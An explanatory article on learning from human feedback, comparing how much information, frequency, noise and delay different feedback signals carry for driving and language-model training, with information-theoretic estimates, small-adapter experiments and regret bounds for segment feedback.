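# Reward signal richness and frequency in learning from human feedback

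## Feedback signals and the properties that matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training computer systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. Engineers have used it for robots, games and image generators, and above all for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A person might score the system every second, judge it once at the end of an attempt, or say only which of two attempts was better. These signals differ in how much information each carries, how often they arrive, how often they are wrong and how late they come, all of which affect how quickly the system improves.

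### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called a reward. At each step the system observes its surroundings and takes an action. Some actions bring a reward, which is higher when things go better. The system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. A trajectory (also called an episode or rollout) is one complete attempt, and a segment is a stretch of a trajectory that someone judges by itself. Training changes the policy to increase the average total reward per trajectory.

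The same terms describe a one-minute drive and a 500-token answer. A driving system's action is a setting of the steering, accelerator and brake, so a system that updates this setting ten times a second takes 600 actions during the drive. A language model's action is the choice of one token, which is a word or a piece of one, so the model takes 500 actions to write the answer. The two tasks involve about the same number of decisions, but they differ greatly in what a person can usefully judge along the way.

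Suppose the drive ends with a scraped wing mirror and a low score. A few of the 600 actions caused the scrape, and finding them is the problem of credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as working out, from limited experience, how much an action affects an outcome. A dense reward, meaning a score at every step or at many points in the trajectory, narrows the search because a low score at second 41 points to whatever the car did just before. With a sparse reward, typically one score at the end, a simple learning algorithm raises or lowers the probability of all 600 actions together, so it needs to average over many drives to separate the harmful actions from the harmless ones.

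### From preference labels to a trained policy

The most direct way to use human feedback is to have a person supply the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is usually impractical because it takes a great deal of effort, learning stalls while the system waits for each number, and people struggle to give numbers consistently. The usual solution is a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgements and then scores new behaviour in the person's place.

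*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that preference labels, which record which of two attempts a person judged better, could train complex behaviour. Much later work follows its design, in which three processes run at once. The policy produces trajectories and updates on the rewards that the reward model predicts. The software picks pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips of one to two seconds, and the person marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

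To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_2 - R_1}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. For each label, the training procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice, and adjusts the network to reduce the total. A choice with a predicted probability of 88% adds 0.13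 to the total and the opposite choice adds 2.1, so labels that contradict the current scores change them most.

Language models go through much the same steps, more often in sequence than all at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early version, people chose the best of four answers, because someone who has already read the prompt can judge extra answers cheaply. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields from 6 to 36 pairs. With the reward model in place, the developers trained the policy π to write answers y to prompts x that maximise, on average,

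$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the language model before this stage. The second term, a KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from π₀, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward model. Each round consists of one prompt, one answer and one score from the reward model.

### Signals for a drive and for an answer

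A person who watches the drive or reads the answer could respond in any of the ways below. The counts assume ten-second segments for the drive, and 25-token sentences and 100-token paragraphs for the answer.

| Signal | One-minute drive | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score at regular points | 60, one per second | 20, one per sentence (500 if per token) |
| Thumbs up or down per segment | 6 | 5, one per paragraph |
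| Takeover | Often 0, sometimes 1 or 2 | 0 or 1, as a rewrite from the first faulty sentence |
| Thumbs up or down on the whole | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison of two whole attempts | 1 per two drives | 1 per two answers |

A person can score each second of a drive from a recording instead of in real time. Kaufmann and colleagues describe reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve of the reward over time with the mouse. They also distinguish two uses of a takeover, or intervention. The learning algorithm can treat the takeover as a sign that the behaviour just before it was bad, or it can learn from the person's own driving during the takeover. In a one-minute drive with ten actions per second, a five-second takeover provides 50 demonstrated actions, but it doesn't show whether the other 55 seconds were good or merely tolerable.

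Frequency is the number of signals per trajectory or per unit of time. A teacher who scores the drive live produces 60 scores a minute, or 3,600 an hour. Comparing two whole drives takes two minutes of watching per label, so an hour yields 30 labels. Reading a pair of 500-token answers, roughly 375 English words each, takes about three minutes at an ordinary pace, so an hour yields 20 labels. Much of the gap comes from the length of what the person judges. Contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of short clips, which is 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour.

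Richness is how much information one signal can carry, measured in bits. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. A score on a longer scale can carry more if the person is able to use the scale, but often they are not. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) argues for binary feedback on the grounds that people find fine-grained scores hard to give. Even when raters give more information, training may discard it. Lambert's book on current practice, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes eight-point scales on which raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer. Developers then reduce the mark to a binary label before they fit the reward model.

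Label noise is the chance that a signal differs from what the person would judge on careful reflection. Nobody can observe that directly, so studies report how often two people agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and labelers erred independently, about 16% of labels would be wrong. The true figure would be lower because some of the disagreement is surely a difference of taste, but higher if raters share mistakes, such as favoring long answers. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for errors when two options are close in quality but predicts almost none when one is much better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random response, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

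### Few labels, many scores

A reward model lets the policy receive feedback more often than people give it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents this as the reason to use one, because it reduces the amount and cost of human feedback, though some is still needed. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the policy then trained on 256,000 answers to a separate set of 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

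The ratio can go much higher. In the online method of Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a rater compares two answers to each of 64 prompts. The reward model scores sixteen answers to each of those prompts and sixteen to each of 64 new ones, which makes 2,048 scored answers for 64 labels. (The rater in these experiments was a larger reward model that stood in for people.)

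Separately, scores can be dense or sparse within one trajectory. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues scores every step, and the formula compares the sums over the two clips, so a label on a whole clip becomes a reward at each step. Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that the standard reward model for language typically scores only the finished answer. The policy then gets one number for 500 tokens. The KL penalty applies at every token, but it measures drift from the starting model and contains no human judgement. The same kind of label can therefore produce a dense training signal for the drive and a sparse one for the answer. In both cases, the extra scores contain no human information beyond what was in the labels, and a mistake in the reward model recurs in every score that depends on it.

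### Three delays

Reward delay is the time between an action and the reward signal for it. Both the task and the person giving feedback contribute to this delay, and a further delay follows before the signal changes the policy.

An action's effect can take time to appear. A car that picks the wrong lane at second 10 may miss its exit at second 40, and a false assumption in the first paragraph of an answer may not cause an error until the conclusion. A teacher can give feedback on the effect before it appears only by predicting it. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the literature often confuses delayed rewards with sparse ones. A score given every second but always four seconds late is dense and delayed, while a score given only when the car arrives is sparse but comes immediately after the last turn of the wheel. Long delays hurt learning because most methods assign credit partly by recency,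 so they reinforce the actions nearest the outcome even when an earlier one deserves the credit.

People also take time to react. *At Human Speed* (2018) puts the average visual reaction time at about 250 milliseconds. Giving feedback can take longer. In the robot-control experiments of *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), people responded about 660 milliseconds after the robot acted. In that time, a system taking ten actions a second takes six or seven actions, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about nine metres.

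Human feedback arrives after the action it refers to, so an algorithm that links each button press to the action at that instant will link it to the wrong one. *DQN-TAMER* found that human feedback could harm algorithms that ignored this delay. One remedy, introduced by Knox and Stone, is to assume a probability distribution for the delay and use it to match each signal to earlier actions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) cautions that performance can suffer greatly if the assumed distribution does not fit the person, although *DQN-TAMER*'s own algorithm still succeeded when the true delays differed from the assumed ones. This problem hardly exists when people rate written answers, because each label is attached to a fixed text. Slow rating costs more money, but the feedback still applies to the right answer.

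Once the person has responded, the feedback may wait before the policy learns from it. What matters then is staleness: how far the system has changed between producing a trajectory and being updated on it. A month-old label is fresh if the policy has stood still, and an hour-old one is stale if the policy has gone through fifty updates. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure staleness in policy versions, for systems that write answers and train at the same time. If version v_t wrote token t of a T-token answer, version c was current when the answer was complete, and training step j uses it, the average staleness is

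$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t) + (j - c)$$

The sum on the right grows while the model is writing, and j − c grows while the finished answer waits in a queue. If version 10 writes the first 250 tokens, version 11 writes the rest, and training uses the answer at step 14, the answer's staleness is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 versions.

Li and colleagues found that allowing older answers slowed early learning, most clearly when answers could be up to eight versions old. *DORA* (2026), which describes another training system of this type, reports almost no loss of quality with a limit of three. Answers one version old were correct less often than fresh ones (55.6% against 58.9%), but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty, because hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to span an update. This comparison measures the quality of the stale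 answers, whereas Li and colleagues tested how well the model learns from them. The results suggest that a lag of a few versions does little harm and a longer one slows learning.

Human labels take far longer to arrive. Lambert describes vendors who deliver them in weekly batches over a typical six-week contract, and he stresses that labels work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. A reward model helps because it can score new answers immediately, but it may have to score kinds of answers that no person has compared.

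### Units of learning speed

Learning speed is improvement per unit of a stated resource, and the choice of resource can determine which method is fastest. The usual choices are trajectories, labels, human time and compute; engineers also measure elapsed time. Theorists often use regret, the total reward a system loses over the course of learning compared with acting optimally from the start.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics with either 5 or 64 attempts at each problem. The model improved faster per training problem with 64 attempts, but it reached comparable accuracy using much less compute with 5. Both versions ended at about the same level. Which setting was faster therefore depends on whether speed is measured by training problems or by compute.

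There is a similar tradeoff between labels and compute. Retraining the reward model and the policy often reduces the number of labels needed, because people always compare answers from a recent policy. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter intervals save more labels but require more retraining from scratch, until the approach becomes "computationally onerous". Their method instead adjusts both networks slightly after every batch. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, it matched what a single round of training achieved with 200,000.

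*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) describes the tradeoff between data and compute as a curve, for methods that learn to predict future reward. Making more updates per item of new data reduces the data needed to reach a target score but increases the compute. In many of the tasks, though, cutting the updates below a certain point uses more data without saving any more compute. Elapsed time is a separate measure from compute because machines can work in parallel. When Li and colleagues discarded the stalest answers, accuracy was 18.7% higher than in unfiltered training over the same elapsed time. They also report a 47.1% saving in processor time, compared with a system that waits for every answer before each update.

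The ranking of two methods can also reverse when they are compared by the teacher's time instead of the number of labels. In an hour, a teacher can give 3,600 live scores of a drive or make 30 comparisons of whole drives. A method that learns from scores could therefore need 100 times as many labels as one that learns from comparisons and still take slightly less of the teacher's time.

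## How many bits a feedback signal can carry

A system can learn from a signal only what it did not already expect. Claude Shannon showed how to measure this information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. His formulas limit how much a system can learn from a thumbs-up, a ranking or a takeover, whatever learning method it uses.

### Verdicts and answers

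An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit, and a one-in-a-hundred event carries 6.6. Suppose a learner expects its attempt to succeed with probability p, and a teacher then tells it only whether it did. A success carries −log₂ p bits and happens a fraction p of the time. A failure carries −log₂(1−p) bits and happens the rest of the time. The average, which Shannon called entropy, is

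$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When the probability of success, p, is 0.5, each outcome carries one bit, so the signal carries one bit on average, the maximum for any two-outcome signal. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits but is so rare that it adds only 0.066 bits to the average. Failures are common but carry so little information that they add only 0.014 bits. The signal therefore carries about 0.08 bits on average.

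If the teacher shows the learner the one right answer instead, the learner receives −log₂ p bits straight away.

| Chance of success | Told right or wrong (bits) | Shown the right answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* uses a toy problem with 100 possible answers. A learner needs to be shown the answer only once, but needs about 100 guesses if it is told only whether each guess is right. The post explains this gap by comparing 6.6 bits for the shown answer with one bit for each verdict. But the verdict on a first guess carries only 0.08 bits, so the ratio is about 82, much closer to the number of guesses.

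Seeing the correct answer gives the learner at least as many bits on average as the verdict, because anyone who sees the answer also knows whether the guess was right. The formulas seem to favor the verdict above 50% because the figure for the answer covers only the case in which the learner's favorite answer is right. At p = 0.9, the answer carries 0.15 bits in that case, while the verdict carries 0.47 bits on average. If the favorite is wrong, the correct answer is much more surprising, and including that case raises the answer's average to at least 0.47 bits.

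A developer with no teacher to supply the right answer can sample from the model until an attempt passes an automatic check, then train on that attempt. At p = 0.01 this takes 100 attempts on average, so the 6.6 bits come to 0.066 bits per attempt, slightly less than the pass/fail verdicts alone would carry.

### Rankings, locations and repeated scores

A signal with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, and it reaches that maximum only when all n values are equally likely. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. The ranking determines six pairwise comparisons, but together they carry less than six bits because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. The gap widens with longer lists. A ranking of nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's labelers received, determines 36 comparisons and carries at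 most 18.5 bits.

Ranking four answers gives up to 1.15 bits per answer read, compared with 0.5 for choosing between two. Picking only the best of four gives up to two bits, which is also 0.5 per answer. An eight-point preference scale could carry three bits per pair, but developers discard at least two of them when they reduce the rating to a binary label.

People can also give information by pointing to where something went wrong. A rater who marks the first faulty sentence in a 20-sentence answer, or marks none, chooses among 21 options and gives up to 4.4 bits. If a driver can take over at any point in a one-minute drive, or not at all, the time of the first takeover to the nearest second carries up to 5.9 bits. In practice both figures are lower because some options are much more likely than others. The corrected sentence or the demonstrated steering adds more information.

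Dense rewards raise the maximum number of bits in proportion to the number of scores. Sixty yes-or-no scores of a one-minute drive could carry 60 bits, while a single verdict at the end could carry one. But if 95% of seconds are fine, each score averages 0.29 bits and the total falls to 17. The total falls further because the scores are not independent. Shannon points out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that the joint entropy of two signals equals the sum of their separate entropies only if the signals are independent. A car drifting out of its lane at second 40 was probably still drifting at second 41, so the second low score adds little information.

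### What noise removes

Now suppose that a label is wrong with probability e. Before the label arrives, the two possible judgements are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the learner knows that the label is right with probability 1−e, so H(e) bits of uncertainty remain. The label has therefore delivered

$$1 - H(e)$$

bits. Shannon's own example was a line that transmits 1,000 binary symbols a second with 1% of them wrong. One might expect 990 bits a second to get through, but the true rate is 919, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. At a 50% error rate half of the symbols are still correct by luck and the line carries nothing at all.

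Human labels are much noisier than that. Take two raters who agree on 75% of pairs, and assume that each errs independently with the same probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.75$$

The solution below one half is an error rate of e = (1 − √0.5)/2, or 14.6%. The entropy at that error rate is 0.60 bits, so one label carries at most 0.40 bits, compared with up to 1 bit if labelers made no errors. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.36 bits for InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed 72.6% of the time.

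The formula also bears on how to allocate a fixed number of labels. Three raters, each with a 14.6% error rate, supply a total of 0.75 bits if they all judge the same pair, and 1.2 bits if each judges a different pair. Labeling new pairs therefore provides more bits than repeating labels, although repeats have other uses, such as measuring how noisy the raters are.

A label carries less information when it is predictable, and noise reduces it further. When a reward model already gives one answer an 88% chance of winning, the label carries at most 0.53 bits on average, even if it is certain to be correct. The reward model's training loss measures how surprising each label is in nats rather than bits, so the penalties of 0.13 and 2.1 from the earlier example equal 0.18 and 3.1 bits.

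### The argument that outcome rewards are information-poor

During pretraining, which comes before any training on rewards, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text and gets the correct answer for every token. If developers then train it on whether its finished attempts succeed, it gets only one pass-or-fail result per attempt.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Models such as GPT-4 choose among about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about three once it can also use the context. Ord takes three bits as typical for most of pretraining.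 As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's parameter storage, which he puts at 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, and again gets three bits per token.

Ord bases his estimate for training on outcomes on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spent 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each attempt at a competition mathematics problem. A verdict on such an attempt gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, he guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million. Dividing three bits by these rates gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million, so his headline range is rough. The trend matters more than the exact figures, because the rate keeps falling as tasks get longer.

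Low success rates reduce the bits per attempt, just as long attempts reduce the number of attempts per unit of compute. The information gained per unit of compute is the product of the two. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same compute, as the smooth scaling curves of language models suggest, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 spends four-fifths of its training below a success rate of 1 in 10, where verdicts carry less than half a bit and mostly far less. The learning signal is also erratic at this stage. With a success rate of 1%, 72% of batches of 32 attempts contain no success, which gives a method that compares attempts with their group's average no learning signal.

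A pass-or-fail verdict carries the most information when the chance of success is near 50%. This explains why developers pretrain a model before they train it on outcomes, and why they raise the difficulty of problems as it improves. Self-play has worked well in board games partly because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), written by John Schulman with colleagues at that AI company, gives the argument a mathematical form. It applies to policy gradient methods, the standard way to train language models on rewards. After one attempt, such a method changes the policy's parameters by

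$$G = S \times A$$

S is the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more probable. A, the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than expected. S may contain billions of numbers, but the learner can compute all of them without seeing any reward. Whatever the update reveals about the unknown reward function R must therefore come through the single number A. Processing a signal cannot add information to it, so

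$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

The left side is the information about R in the update, given everything that has happened so far, and B is the number of values A can take. With right-or-wrong rewards, B is 2, so the update can carry at most one bit about R. Schulman writes this as O(1) bits per episode, which means the amount does not grow with the length of the episode or the size of the model.

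The limit comes from giving one reward at the end. With a separate score for each token, it would grow with the number of tokens. Ord notes that a final score given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Thinking Machines caution that the limit may hold only for policy gradients. A learner that also tries to predict its observations can get more information from each attempt. For instance, a car that learns to predict its next camera image receives information with every frame, without a teacher.

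### Tests with very small updates

If outcome training delivers so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each large weight matrix W. The shared inner dimension of B and A, called the rank, sets how many parameters the adapter has.

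The training run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has rank 1 and three million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so this adapter could hold about six million bits, far more than the run could provide. It reached the same accuracy as training all eight billion parameters, within the noise of the runs. In supervised training on large sets of written answers, however, learning slowed once low-rank adapters ran out of capacity.

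The 320,000 figure is too high. All 32 verdicts on a problem are based on the same correct answer, so at most they show which of the model's distinct final answers is correct, or that none is. With at most 33 possibilities, the verdicts can carry only about five bits per problem, or 50,000 bits for the whole run.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the update much further. In their method, TinyLoRA, fixed random matrices define a few directions in which the weights can move, and training sets only the distance along each one. All layers can share the same distances. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters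 and 84% with 120.

Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 verdicts. Everything the model learned from those verdicts is stored in a final update of 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The size of the gain is less certain. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but a results table lists 88.2%, a figure from another study, which would mean the 13 parameters added only about three and a half points. Averages over six mathematics tests are clearer. The untrained model scored 40.3%, the 13-parameter version 50.1% and the fully trained model 55.2%, so the 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

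Morris and colleagues suggest that the model could already do the mathematics and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama's results fit this explanation, since it barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The experiments cover only mathematics and don't measure how large an update a model would need to learn a skill it lacks.

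*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford student project, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with one reward per answer, per reasoning step or per token. Across 54 runs, rank-1 adapters matched full training with all three kinds of reward, although the denser rewards should have needed higher ranks if information filled up the adapters. The success of a small adapter is therefore poor evidence that a reward carried few bits. However, each run had only 1,600 attempts of up to 1,536 tokens, perhaps too few to fill even a rank-1 adapter, and the 100 test problems leave an error of about five percentage points.

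### Which bits matter

A bit about the outcome of a task counts the same as a bit about the exact wording of a sentence along the way. Next-token prediction supplies about three bits per token, but most of them concern details such as which of two synonyms an author chose. A binary verdict on the outcome supplies at most one bit, but that bit is about the goal. For succeeding at the task, most of what a model learns from prediction is noise, which can obscure the relevant part.

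Morris and colleagues describe how training on outcomes separates useful features of a solution from irrelevant ones. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and they differ in many ways. Features that help, such as checking a result, tend to appear in attempts that earn reward, so their effects add up over many updates. Irrelevant features appear equally often in good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel out. A single written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model in supervised training has to imitate all of them.

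This helps to explain how pretrained models improve so quickly on so little information. In Gernitis's experiment, 100 updates using 1,600 right-or-wrong verdicts, which carry at most 1,600 bits, raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%. The per-token reward supplied up to 1,500 times as many scores but raised accuracy only to about 43% in the same number of updates. The verdicts measured whether the answer was right, while the per-token scores came from a larger model and measured how closely the student resembled it (a technique called on-policy distillation). On a similar scale, *Tina*, which trained small adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports a reasoning gain of more than 20% at a tiny fraction of the usual computing cost.

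All of this is consistent with the ceilings. A few relevant bits are enough when pretraining has already brought the model close to the behavior developers want. A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its rewards, which is why early game-playing systems needed so much practice at games that people pick up in minutes. No one has taught a network English from verdicts alone, and the table above shows why this would be impractical. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, matching the information in one correct token would take over 90,000 verdicts.

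Ord similarly suggests that outcome training succeeds because it builds great depth in a narrow area, while pretraining on text about everything builds breadth. His example is DeepMind's Atari systems, which became superhuman at single games, although training on one game usually interfered with learning another. If he is right, scarce information would mainly limit improvement on tasks that developers didn't train for. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, because the small-update experiments trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

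### From ceilings to learning speed

The information in a feedback signal limits how much a learner can gain from it. A policy gradient method cannot extract more than one bit from a single right-or-wrong verdict, and 1,000 labels chosen by coin flip contain no information about what the raters wanted. But a higher limit does not guarantee faster learning, as Ord points out, because the learner may not absorb all the information it receives.

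A feedback signal can also contain information that the learner cannot use. An encrypted answer key contains every answer, but it is useless to a student without the password. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) cites a measure called V-information, which is based on this distinction between delivered and usable information. For feedback, the most relevant quantity would be the usable information about the goal, but no one has a simple formula for it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a tutorial based partly on communication theory, likewise ties data efficiency to which information a system seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

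Attempts to connect the ceilings to measured speed have had mixed success. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model. He finds that using 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning gives the same gain as letting the model use 100 times more compute when it answers. In a blog version, *How well does RL scale?*, he estimates that a gain the size of one GPT generation, which took 100 times more pretraining, would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. He notes that this fits with how inefficiently reinforcement learning gains information.

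The fit is only partial. A fixed handicap, even a thousandfold one, multiplies the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor, so it doesn't change how many times more compute the next improvement requires. Attempts that grow longer during training could change that multiple. If their length rises in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute rises with the square of that number. Getting 100 times more verdicts would then take 10,000 times more compute, which is still well short of the millionfold figure. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, so the millionfold figure may be far off.

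### Labels from people

Most of this debate concerns answers that software can check, such as math solutions and code that must pass a test. The software's verdicts are almost free of noise, and producing them adds little work beyond the attempt itself. Human labels are scarce and noisy, so the limits on information per label are more restrictive. At 0.40 bits per label, it takes two and a half labels to supply as much information as one perfect verdict could.

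One advantage of comparisons over verdicts is that they can stay informative when a model almost always fails. If 99% of its attempts fail, a rater who says only whether each one is acceptable gives 0.08 bits per attempt, even without errors. A rater who compares two failures can still give a full bit, because both answers come from the same model and each is equally likely beforehand to be the better one. Comparisons can therefore show which way to improve the model long before it succeeds at anything, provided that people can tell which of two bad answers is worse.

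Scoring more answers with a reward model does not raise the limit on how much information the human feedback carries. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on roughly 33,000 rankings, each holding at most 4.6 to 18.5 bits. Together they hold at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits, or 19 to 76 kilobytes, before allowing for noise. The network's knowledge of language from pretraining helps it apply that information to new answers.

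The claim that outcome bits are all about the goal is weaker for human labels. A test that checks a sum measures whether the sum is right, but a rater's choice reflects the answer's length and tone and the rater's own taste as well as the answer's quality. If most raters favor long answers, their labels carry information about a preference that developers may not want the model to learn, and the noise formula treats this information as signal because the raters agree.

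Feedback on driving differs most clearly from feedback on language in how much information a person can give per hour. If we assume for simplicity that every label carries 0.40 bits, an hour of comparing 500-token answers yields at most 8 bits, and an hour of comparing one-minute drives yields 12. Comparing clips of one or two seconds, at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, yields between 288 and 480. Scoring a drive every second would yield 1,440 if each score added new information. Even if only one in ten did, the teacher would still supply 144 bits, 18 times as much as the person comparing written answers.

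## What theorems say about frequency, delay and dense rewards

Counting bits shows how much information a learner could get from a signal, but not how much reward it loses while it learns. Theorists call this loss regret and prove bounds on it. An upper bound limits how much a particular algorithm can lose, while a lower bound is an amount that any algorithm must lose on at least one task in a class. When the two bounds are close, no other algorithm can have a much smaller worst-case loss on that class of tasks.

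In most of these results, regret over K trajectories grows in proportion to √K, so the average loss per trajectory shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Doubling the factor multiplying √K therefore quadruples the number of trajectories needed to reach a given average loss.

### Thumbs up or down on each segment

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, asked how much a learner gains when a person judges a trajectory in pieces. Their model cuts a trajectory of H steps into m segments of equal length. (H is a number of steps here, not an entropy.) Every step has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max. The learner sees its own states and actions, but feedback comes only at the end of each segment. In one version the feedback is the segment's total reward plus some noise. In the other it is a thumbs up or down, and a segment with total reward x gets a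 thumbs up with probability

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, is the Bradley–Terry formula with the segment competing against a fixed score of zero.

Their algorithm for thumbs fits an estimate of the rewards to all past labels. It then adds random noise to the estimate, most where it has least data, and follows the policy that would be best if the noisy estimate were true. The noise makes it try actions it knows little about. Its regret grows as √K, multiplied by a factor of

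$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

If the one-minute drive is divided into 20 steps of three seconds, each with a maximum reward of 0.5, then H·r_max = 10. The factor is e⁵ (about 148) with a single thumbs up or down for the whole drive, and e (about 2.7) with five segments. The same figures apply to a 500-token answer of 20 sentences that a rater judges either whole or paragraph by paragraph.

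The reason lies in the slope of the sigmoid, which is

$$\mu'(x) = \frac{1}{e^{x} + e^{-x} + 2}$$

The slope is 0.25 at x = 0, 0.105 at x = 2 and only 0.000045 at x = 10. Where the curve is flat, a better drive and a slightly worse one get almost the same labels. For example, if one policy earns 10 points per drive and another earns 9, and each gets 10,000 whole-drive labels, the better policy would collect about 0.5 thumbs down on average and the worse one about 1.2. That difference could easily be due to chance. With five segments per drive, the counts are about 5,960 and 7,090 out of 50,000, a difference too large to be due to chance.

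### Diminishing returns from more segments

No algorithm can escape the exponential factor. With S states and A actions, Du and colleagues prove that on some tasks every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c_0\right)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{SAmK}$$

where c₀ can be any small positive number, provided that K is large enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, removed the c₀. They describe each state and action by d known numerical features instead of listing them all, and their lower bound is of the order of exp(H·r_max/2m) · d√(mK).

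Both lower bounds also contain √m, which grows as the segments get shorter and limits the gain from shortening them. The table gives the number of trajectories and labels needed to reach a fixed average loss, relative to the numbers needed with five segments. It assumes H·r_max = 10 and treats the bound of Liu and colleagues as exact.

| Segments | Exponential factor | Factor times √m | Trajectories needed | Labels needed |
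|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 | 596 | 119 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 0.89 | 3.6 |

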